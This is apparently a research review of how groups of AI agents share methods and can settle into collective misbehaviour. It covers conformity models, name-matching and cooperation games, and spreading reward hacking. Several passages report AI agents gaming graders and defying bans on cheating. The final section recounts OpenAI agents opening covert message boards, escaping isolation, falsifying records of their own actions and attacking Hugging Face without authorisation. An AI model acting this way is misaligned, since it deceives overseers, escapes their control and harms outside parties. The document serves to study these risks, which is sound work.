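Most agents in these experiments had instructions to share or a tool for copying. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such instructions. Groups of five copies of one model had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could sample eight points per function. Some groups had a message board, but the prompt did not tell agents to use it or mention that other agents were working on the same functions.

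Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. Gemini 4 Argon's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where always answering zero earns about 0.5 and a perfect prediction earns 1. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 never posted. Agents running Anthropic's larger model, Fable 5.1, usually solved the problems alone and then posted a summary, often when no other agents were left to read it. Argon's agents did best partly because they planned together before sampling. In one run, an agent asked the others to wait to send queries until the first results were in.

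The board may have helped mainly by supplying more data. Five agents with eight samples each have 40 between them, while an agent working apart has eight. When Eichhorn and colleagues allowed each agent 32 samples, the gains for Sol and Astra almost disappeared. They did not repeat this test with Argon. Researchers could separate the value of sharing methods from the value of sharing data by giving a lone agent all 40 samples. The groups also started afresh in every run, so they could not build on what they had worked out in earlier runs.

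### Against one stronger model

Few studies compare a group with a stronger model, and those that do point in different directions.

| Study | Compared with the same number apart | Were costs equal? | Compared with a stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, games | Sharing was better | No, but matching the team cost more | The stronger model was far better |
| Park and colleagues, packing shapes | Sharing was better | Equal agent-hours in the shorter test | Sharing was better |
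| Zhuang, training | Sharing was better than isolated training | Unclear | The larger models were better |
| Anthropic, 45 agents | Similar cost per flaw in the core code | Adjusted by tokens | No comparison |
| Jha and colleagues, skill files | No clear difference | Yes | No comparison |
| Eichhorn and colleagues, functions | Better for three of 13 models | No, sharing gave access to more data | Better for Argon, with more data |

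The result that most favors sharing comes from a puzzle in which agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle. Over runs of up to 72 hours, the best team of four Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.910, while the best of 12 lone agents running the more capable Opus 4.6 scored 0.893. A team of three Sonnet agents had scored 0.945 in an earlier three-hour test. So a group of weaker models can sometimes beat a stronger one, at least when a program can score each attempt exactly.

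Such an advantage can disappear quickly as newer models arrive. Teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed on it easily. POLIS narrowed the gap between its small models and models with more than 70 billion parameters but did not close it. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, a group using Opus 4.8 found 41, while the group using Mythos Preview found 266, so the choice of model may have mattered more than the forum.

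A developer can use both a better model and a group, though, and stronger models often make better use of one another. In the digit-recognition task, team members could already produce good programs alone, and sharing still reduced program size by more than a third. Groups of Mythos 5 models were also much better at pooling facts than groups of weaker models. An evaluator who tests a new model only on its own would learn that it is more capable, but not how much more it could achieve in a group.

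### What builds up without a score

The agents in these experiments mostly had a fixed task and a score to improve. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world with neither. Twenty agents running a DeepSeek model started on a grid, where they had to find food and could reproduce. Each lived for at most 100 time steps. Agents could leave written artefacts, such as maps and proposals, which others could read and edit after the writer had died. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps, and used a Claude model to work out which artefacts drew on earlier ones.

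In the standard version, food was scarce and agents received little guidance. The longest line of artefacts, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 generations. One line began with notes about first meetings and developed into a protocol for sharing food energy. When food was plentiful and agents had longer memories, the longest line averaged 102 generations, although a larger share of the artefacts were highly novel. When agents could not read existing artefacts, the lines stayed short.

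| Version of the world | Average survival, in time steps |
|---|---|
| Agents could not read artefacts | 2,251 |
| Standard | 1,671 |
| Longer memory | 755 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 |
| Prompt encouraged creativity | 108 |

The societies told to be creative collapsed soonest because their members wrote many artefacts but neglected food and reproduction. The researchers suggest that longer memories overloaded agents with information, which may explain why societies with plentiful food also died out early.

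The version in which agents could not read artefacts is only a rough equivalent of working apart, because they could still send messages. Its societies nevertheless outlasted the standard ones. In the standard version, artefacts changed, spread through social learning and built on one another, but they did not help the population survive longer. If improvement is measured by survival, the artefacts fail the third core criterion. The writing did become somewhat more complex when agents could read earlier artefacts, but added complexity does not necessarily make a plan better.

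Jones and Hauert's study of three agents raises the same difficulty. Characters in the agents' shared text store became corrupted over several cycles, and the system deleted entries after about 16 cycles. Some invented names still lasted for nearly all of a 100-cycle run because the agents kept rewriting the texts that contained them. The agents were told only to "explore and play", so nothing measured whether later texts were better, and the study shows that culture persisted but not that it improved. Jones and Hauert also did not run a version without decay, so it is unclear whether the agents kept rewriting texts because they needed to save them.

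*GlossoGen* measures success more clearly. In its main task, only one agent can see the symptoms of a fictional alien, and only its partner knows the treatments. Each character they send uses up time. With 2,000 characters, pairs using GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 wrote in English and succeeded in 92% of rounds. With only 150, pairs that could discuss their results between rounds developed codes such as "@L12gA", which stood for a full sentence about playing a gentle tone for 12 seconds. These pairs still failed most rounds, but the best run succeeded 80% of the time. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, never succeeded with 150 characters.

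The researchers then replaced the agent that saw the symptoms with a newcomer, who could study up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on its code. The success rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each round the newcomer had seen. Newcomers running Llama did much worse, but some could use a language invented by Sonnet agents. Llama therefore gained from others an ability it had failed to develop on its own, though it still had a stronger partner.

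This experiment meets three of the core criteria: the language changed, others learned it, and it improved performance. It does not test the fourth, because there was only one handover and the new pair had no discussion stage to refine the language. A fuller test would replace agents repeatedly, let each new pair revise the language, and measure whether the tenth pair did better than the first.

### Large directed teams

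The most impressive results from groups of agents come from large teams working to a plan. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents began translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean could check, and they finished in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem.

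Division of labour explains much of the speed. Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens, which would take one agent almost four years at 50 tokens a second. The plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, which already divided the problem into parts, and Lean could check each part. Agents could therefore work on different theorems at the same time without having to learn better methods from one another.

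However, the agents did share their work. The system kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse it, and agents checked one another's statements. An agent that joined late could start from thousands of results that others had proved. This resembles cumulative culture in human mathematics, where new results depend on old ones. But an agent that uses a result the plan assigned to another agent has not necessarily become better at proving theorems.

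In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents and a shared database. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the team, which used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the team finished in 30 hours, with one agent leading 999 others and no human directing them. That was about nine times as fast as the first attempt, but the team was at least ten times as large and used a newer model. The additional agents alone could account for the whole speedup.

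A better experiment would keep the model, the plan and the computing power the same and vary what agents could learn from one another. In one team, agents could use each other's theorems but see only the statements. In another, they could also read the proofs, the failed attempts and notes on which techniques worked. If both teams improved at the same rate on new theorems, division of labour would be the better explanation. If the second team's lead grew as its notes accumulated, shared methods would be making its members more capable.

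## Whether groups of well-behaved agents can settle into bad behaviour

Agents that pass on methods can also pass on bad behaviour. A group that behaves badly even though each member behaves well alone would be the best evidence that testing a single instance misses something important.

Harm counts as collective misalignment only if it disappears when the same agents do the same job without contact with each other. It must also continue without a saboteur, since otherwise the problem is the saboteur rather than the group.

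Some groups fail because of a flaw that every member already had. In the economic games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, models that reason before answering cooperated less than other models, and groups with more of these reasoning models earned less. An evaluator could have predicted those losses by testing the models one at a time.

Corruption by one bad agent is harder to separate from collective misalignment. An evaluator can remove the bad agent and see whether the others recover. If they do, that agent was causing the problem. If they keep behaving badly, the group is now sustaining a problem that the bad agent started.

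Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment that made the right comparison, between a team of agents with different roles and a single agent in the same scenario. The team converged on a misleading explanation of events and kept to it after accurate information arrived. The single agent did not. Each agent in the team had shortened the explanation to suit its own job, and later agents inherited the shortened version, much as details disappear along a transmission chain.

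### How a group can have two stable states

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, by the physicist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of how groups get stuck. Each population had 50 agents, all copies of one model, and each agent supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At every step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own last answer, and was neither told nor rewarded to agree with the majority.

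The researchers describe the state of the group by m, which is opinion A's lead over opinion B as a fraction of the whole group:

m = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / group size

So m is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost every model and topic, the probability that an agent picked A followed the same curve:

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

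Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The term β measures conformity, so a larger β means that an agent's choice follows the majority more sharply. The term h measures the model's own leaning. If h is 0.1, an agent facing an even split acts as an unbiased agent would if A were ahead by 55% to 45%. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pushes them all one way.

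Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so agents conform fairly strongly and lean slightly towards A.

| Agents supporting A, out of 50 | Current share for A | Chance that the next agent picks A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 98% | 99% | Stays about the same |
| 25 | 50% | 60% | A gains |
| 22 | 44% | 48% | A gains |
| 18 | 36% | 33% | A loses |
| 10 | 20% | 12% | A loses |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | Stays about the same |

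The group settles at about 49 supporters of A if it starts with more than about 20, and at about 2 if it starts with fewer. If it starts with 10, nearly everyone ends up supporting B, although the same agents would favour A in an evenly split group.

A group has two stable states only if β is above 1 and h is small enough. When β is 2, the limit for h is about 0.27, which corresponds to an agent that picks A 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. If agents lean towards A more strongly than that, the group always returns to A. If they lean towards it less strongly, the group may settle on the other option.

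A group of well-behaved agents can get stuck in the wrong state, but usually only if something pushes it there. In the example, even a mild preference for A makes the group unlikely to go wrong by chance. If all 50 agents first chose independently, each with a 60% chance of picking A, 20 or fewer would pick A only about once in 300 tries.

### How often groups got stuck

De Marzo and colleagues tested 100 pairs of opinions on nine models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. These models are now old and answered with little or no reasoning. The formula implied that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the larger Gemma model, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

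To check these predictions, the researchers chose 20 pairs at random for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered. Gemma groups could get stuck on either side of a question about gender self-identification, but always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels. Changing the wording of the prompt sometimes changed whether groups could get stuck on a pair, so the percentages are less certain than the S-shaped curve.

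The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents changed the prevailing opinion in a group of 50, and the change lasted after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 had no lasting effect. For some questions, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group would be enough to change its opinion.

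By the formula, 15 stubborn supporters of B are needed to tip the worked example's group of 50 away from A. Six stubborn supporters of A could later bring the group back, because the agents themselves lean towards A. If a model leans towards good behaviour, a few reliable agents may therefore be able to rescue a population, even if corrupting it took many more bad ones.

Both β and h describe how one agent responds to a list of opinions, so an evaluator could estimate them by showing a single agent invented lists, without running a population. That weakens the claim that individual tests cannot reveal group failures, though the test must still present the opinions as those of other agents.

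### Names and committed minorities

Conformity is easier to understand when agents gain by agreeing. In the name-matching experiment mentioned earlier, from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), paired agents each earned 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could usually remember their last five encounters.

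Llama 3.1 agents with no memory, choosing between the letters Q and M, picked M 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 populations settled on M. The bias came from how agents responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

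Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how many agents committed to one name it took to overturn a population that had settled on the other. The preferred name in the table is the one populations usually chose when they started without memories.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the preferred name | Committed agents needed to overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
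| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less popular name without any pressure. At the other extreme, 16 of the 24 agents were committed, so they were a two-thirds majority. The results give no general threshold for how large a minority must be to be dangerous, because that depends on both the model and what the group already does.

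In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used names with more social meaning. They measured how four models responded to each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters, then used those responses to simulate much larger populations. Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a model's bias. For example, Llama 3.1 agents with no memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

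Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 almost always. A test of ten agents would therefore have underestimated the bias of a thousand. However, Flint and colleagues predicted these results from how single agents responded to different histories. An evaluator who tested only agents with empty memories would have missed the bias.

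### Cooperation over generations

An agent gives up nothing by agreeing on a name, but cooperation often requires a sacrifice. Vallinder and Hughes studied this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Each of 12 agents began with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one member of a pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice as much. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. Donors could see what the recipient had last given and a short history of earlier donations by the recipient's partners.

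After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for the next generation. Over ten generations, average wealth rose substantially with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes also let agents pay to take resources from others. Punishment helped Claude agents cooperate, but Gemini agents punished so often that they became poorer.

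Claude's success depended on how a run began. In the three runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average. In the other two, they gave 44% and 47%. This looks like another case of two stable states, though five runs are too few to locate a tipping point.

It is unclear whether the populations learned that generous agents do better. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Each model may have rewritten the advice to suit its own habits, as in a transmission chain. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out this problem and adds a condition without selection to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selecting successful agents.

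Vallinder and Hughes used models from 2024, and the nearest test with newer ones used different games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users who earned more. When agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

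The payoffs explain much of this. In one of the games, an agent that contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four but only 0.03 units in a group of 64, so free-riding has a larger advantage in larger groups. Willis and colleagues also asked for the selfish strategies from the start, so their experiment shows selection spreading existing bad behaviour rather than good agents turning bad.

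Newer models may still lack some of the judgement that cooperation needs. Theorists find that reputation can sustain stable cooperation only if people accept refusals to help those who have behaved badly. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given only basic information, approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all refusals, whatever the recipient's reputation.

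Cooperation among agents is not always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent rival firms and agree to fix prices. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* found coordination resembling collusion among agents that had to compete for scarce resources, although nobody had told them to collude.

### Cheats and whistleblowers

Google DeepMind's mathematics agents began cheating while doing realistic work. Import AI reports that 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 problems and explicitly told not to cheat. After 57 minutes they had solved 37. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had apparently solved the remaining 34. The method spread through the shared library of accepted solutions and later through messages.

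Only 14 of the agents cheated. Nine used the trick readily, while five hesitated and then joined in. Some of the five concluded that the ban was a bluff, since the grader kept accepting false proofs. Others had watched cheats claim problems that they themselves were trying to solve honestly.

Another 24 agents refused to cheat. They warned others, filed bug reports and asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit, and one announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Their protest failed because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and agents could not remove false proofs from the library. The other 62 agents never noticed the trick. Most of the group had therefore not adopted a bad norm, but the rules let a small minority determine the result.

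*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more systematically how cheating spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

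Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone under the basic instructions. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat.

However, agents sometimes cheated without a group. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. That statement may have sounded like permission. Testing a lone agent with it would have exposed the weakness, but the basic test without it made the model look much safer than it was.

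Vaid also placed one agent that always cheated in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early enough. When the record contained one cheat but did not show whether it had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second to 2. But in another experiment, once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This may help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers had so little effect, since false proofs were already in the library when they objected.

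Cheating spread quickly, but there is less evidence that the habit lasts, and the results do not show that newcomers inherit it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on another problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the comparison group's 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem.

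The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A strong enough rule in the model may therefore protect a whole group. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so behaving well on one task does not guarantee behaving well on another.

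### Evidence from Moltbook and the AI Village

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. The site's agents also work as coding agents or personal assistants, so they could carry habits from the site into that work.

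*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. But agents in one community may write alike because they discuss the same subject or run on the same model. Showing that they influenced one another would require changing what some agents see, as Vaid did.

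Other figures suggest that most agents had little opportunity to influence anyone. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of upvotes. There were far fewer posts than registered agents, so nearly half of the agents cannot have posted. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the activity is social or largely an "as-if performance", and looks for agents that repeatedly reply to one another and sustain conversations.

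Some of what looks like machine culture on Moltbook may be human, if people used exposed access keys to post as agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", which reported that an exposed database had revealed millions of such keys. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, describes Moltbook as having no human users in its interactions.

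In the AI Village, agents leave notes for their successors, and these notes could pass a bad habit from one instance to the next. Researchers could test whether this happens by withholding the notes from some agents and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest.

### Whether names and opinions tell us about values

A matching game rewards agents for adopting their partner's name for something, so we can't infer from an agent's willingness to switch from Q to M whether it would help conceal a fraud. Flint and colleagues accept that this limit applies even when the names refer to race or sexuality.

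Opinions are closer to values, but De Marzo and colleagues also define misalignment by what the group would normally choose. If a model leans towards cats and a population gets stuck on dogs, they count that as misalignment. The agents' answers also had no consequences, so a population that can get stuck supporting fossil fuels when its agents only state opinions might still refuse to falsify an emissions report.

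Models can conform to a group even when they know the right answer. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted classic experiments in which people judge simple images. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, models answered every question correctly when alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that others had done so. They conformed more when the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when these were "kids" or "chatbots". Trusting experts is often sensible, so this does not show that the models have bad values, but the same deference could lead an agent to accept a bad norm from a group that seems authoritative.

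The cheating experiments provide the best evidence about values, because agents did things their instructions expressly forbade. They also suggest that researchers could put the conformity model to better use by testing whether agents report a fault or hide it, rather than whether they support cats or dogs, and varying how many others appear to have hidden it. A low β or a large h in favour of reporting would make it harder for a population to get stuck hiding faults. The test would have to use lists as long as those agents will see in practice, because in De Marzo's experiments the models' own leanings tended to weaken as groups grew from 20 to 500.

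## The message boards built by OpenAI's agents in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart built several message boards and used them to share what they learned. In July, agents on one of these boards bypassed their isolation, tried to deceive the grader scoring their work, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

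OpenAI published its own report in August. On the same day, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its joint investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From May to July

The first board grew out of training tasks that agents could not complete. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By late June, they were passing techniques to one another. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

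On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the system that held the board. OpenAI replaced the system two days later, which erased the messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. OpenAI's later report suggests the shutdown was less deliberate than that, since the leaders in charge of incidents did not yet know about the board or understand its importance.

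Testing resumed on 7 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. By the next day, some of them had built new boards. The busiest one drew 53 agents and 1,188 messages in its first three hours. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

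About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have joined only briefly. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of an OpenAI system. An alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting everything down.

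### What passed from agent to agent

The best-documented case of a practice spreading is the use of mailboxes, places on the board reserved for messages to one agent. An agent made the first on the evening of 9 July because the main list had become too long, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, made its own for the same reason and told others how to use it. The idea spread slowly. About eight hours later, an agent inspected a seven-minute-old mailbox and copied the pattern. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

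The two separate inventions resemble the identical branch names in Anthropic's game experiment, where copies of one model made the same choice in the same situation. The later copying is better evidence of culture because the agent looked at another agent's work before acting.

Agents also developed a way to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least three seem to have managed it before the method became popular, but other agents didn't adopt their versions. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted its version with reusable code, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had used the technique successfully. Early on 11 July, a different agent removed one of the technique's main limitations, and two more produced stronger versions that morning. About 7% of the agents whose records METR studied used some form of it.

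METR suspects that the earliest versions failed to spread because their inventors did not package them for others, although errors in its reconstructed timings could also explain the order. The later history meets the four core criteria for cumulative culture if "improvement" means each version could do more than the last. As far as METR could tell, none of the versions had improved any agent's score by 13 July.

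One agent also passed its knowledge to a chosen successor. About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder, whose budget was running low, reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a dossier of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then skipped an inspection because the founder had already done it.

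Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this successor the "new boss". While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The dossier is cultural transmission, but the assignments are mostly division of labour, since an agent can carry out an order without learning a method.

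The agents also passed on mistakes. Within hours they had a general way to produce correct answers, and submitting those answers would have given them full marks. They held back because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI ran no such check. Agents that had seen an answer called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look. Much of the agents' later work on the board, including most of their interest in Hugging Face, was aimed at getting past the check they imagined.

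Each agent could have reached the mistaken belief alone, because its instructions and the paper describing ExploitGym both suggested it. But the vocabulary and the warnings came from interaction among the agents. They resemble a taboo, and they show that a population can refine its methods for days without testing the assumption behind them.

### Rules, signatures and risks taken for the group

Agents that shared tools soon interfered with one another's work, so they developed rules to prevent this. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" had the sole right to change something. In one case, an owner stopped responding and the shared file it looked after disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It found a precedent in which another agent had waited and then stepped in, so it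 announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and accepted the takeover.

The rules often worked less well. An agent can follow the form of a rule without serving its purpose. One invited vetoes on a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them, too little time for anyone to object. Another discovered that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD.

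On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. About half an hour later, a coordinating agent began to sign its instructions cryptographically, which lets readers check that a message comes from the holder of a particular secret key. Within another two and a half hours, 18 more agents had published keys, and the 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR saw a later wave of agents adopt signing from this group, but did not study them because they fell outside the dates its study covered.

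The model already knew about cryptographic signatures from its training. What spread on the board was a local custom about when to use them.

Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. In an early case, an agent agreed to test a dangerous action on itself and said it would report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Recruiters later looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case writing "please honor commit".

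These agents gave up less than it seems, because many believed that they were already "poisoned" and could not pass. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its score too high. Still, the volunteers gained nothing from results that arrived after they had stopped, and METR did not notice agents free-riding on others' work.

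### Could one agent have got as far?

METR's investigators think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best evidence is the risky experiments, some of which showed what happened after an agent submitted its work and stopped running. The other agents on the board could read the result, but a lone agent never could, however much time it had.

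The judgement is less certain for other milestones, and METR says it would need more experiments to know how hard they were. It also cannot tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, since they never found a general way past the check they feared. Comparing the board with a single long-lived agent also leaves out the most important control for culture, 1,200 agents working separately with the same computing power. Those agents might have made some of the same discoveries, since agents on the board often invented things independently.

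The board did at least help agents abandon some bad ideas. When their working environments began to restart without warning, one agent blamed a memory shortage. Others reported restarts without a shortage, and the theory lost support. An agent working alone that had seen only one restart could not have made that comparison.

### Why nearly everyone joined the attack

The agents had a goal in common, so conformity may not be the only reason more than 90% of the group joined the attack. METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could give several reasons. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

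Many of these agents had also been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. The attack therefore only partly fits the definition of collective misalignment, because individual agents were already willing to cheat. The agents got the target, the tools and perhaps the permission from the board. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

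The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, cites a case from OpenAI's account of the incident. An agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The sender had no authority to give permission, so the group's customs had replaced the developer's instructions.

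The same customs could restrain agents. One agent asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. But in roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

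### How much of it was in the weights

Shared training is the main alternative explanation to culture. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to persist and to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI reports that, in rare cases during training, agents also used improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

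The difficulty of the tasks also pushed agents toward the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Persistent copies of one model that are stuck on tasks they can't solve may all start looking for help without learning the habit from anyone.

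After OpenAI erased the first board in early July, agents built new ones that month, which helps to separate the explanations. These agents had no old messages to read, but OpenAI had trained their model while the first board existed. They could have inherited the idea only through the weights, or they may have worked it out afresh. The founder of the main July board did not know of another board that had started about five hours earlier, and its reasoning shows it gradually realising that it could leave messages for other agents.

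| Link between earlier and later agents | What was available to the later agents | Could shared training explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| First board to the July boards | Weights trained while the first board existed | Yes, as could independent invention |
| Founder to its successor | A dossier of recent findings | No, not the specific findings |
| July agents to a later wave on the board | Signed messages and public keys | Partly, since the model already knew about signing |
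| July agents to a different model on 19 July | Stored code and other material | No, not the specific material |

For the argument about populations, the most important event is that the agents of 19 July reused material earlier agents had stored. According to OpenAI, the later agents ran on a different internal model and in a separate evaluation run, so they could use this material without being copies of the same model. But this is a single case of reuse, and OpenAI's report does not show the later agents adopting the earlier group's rules or goals.

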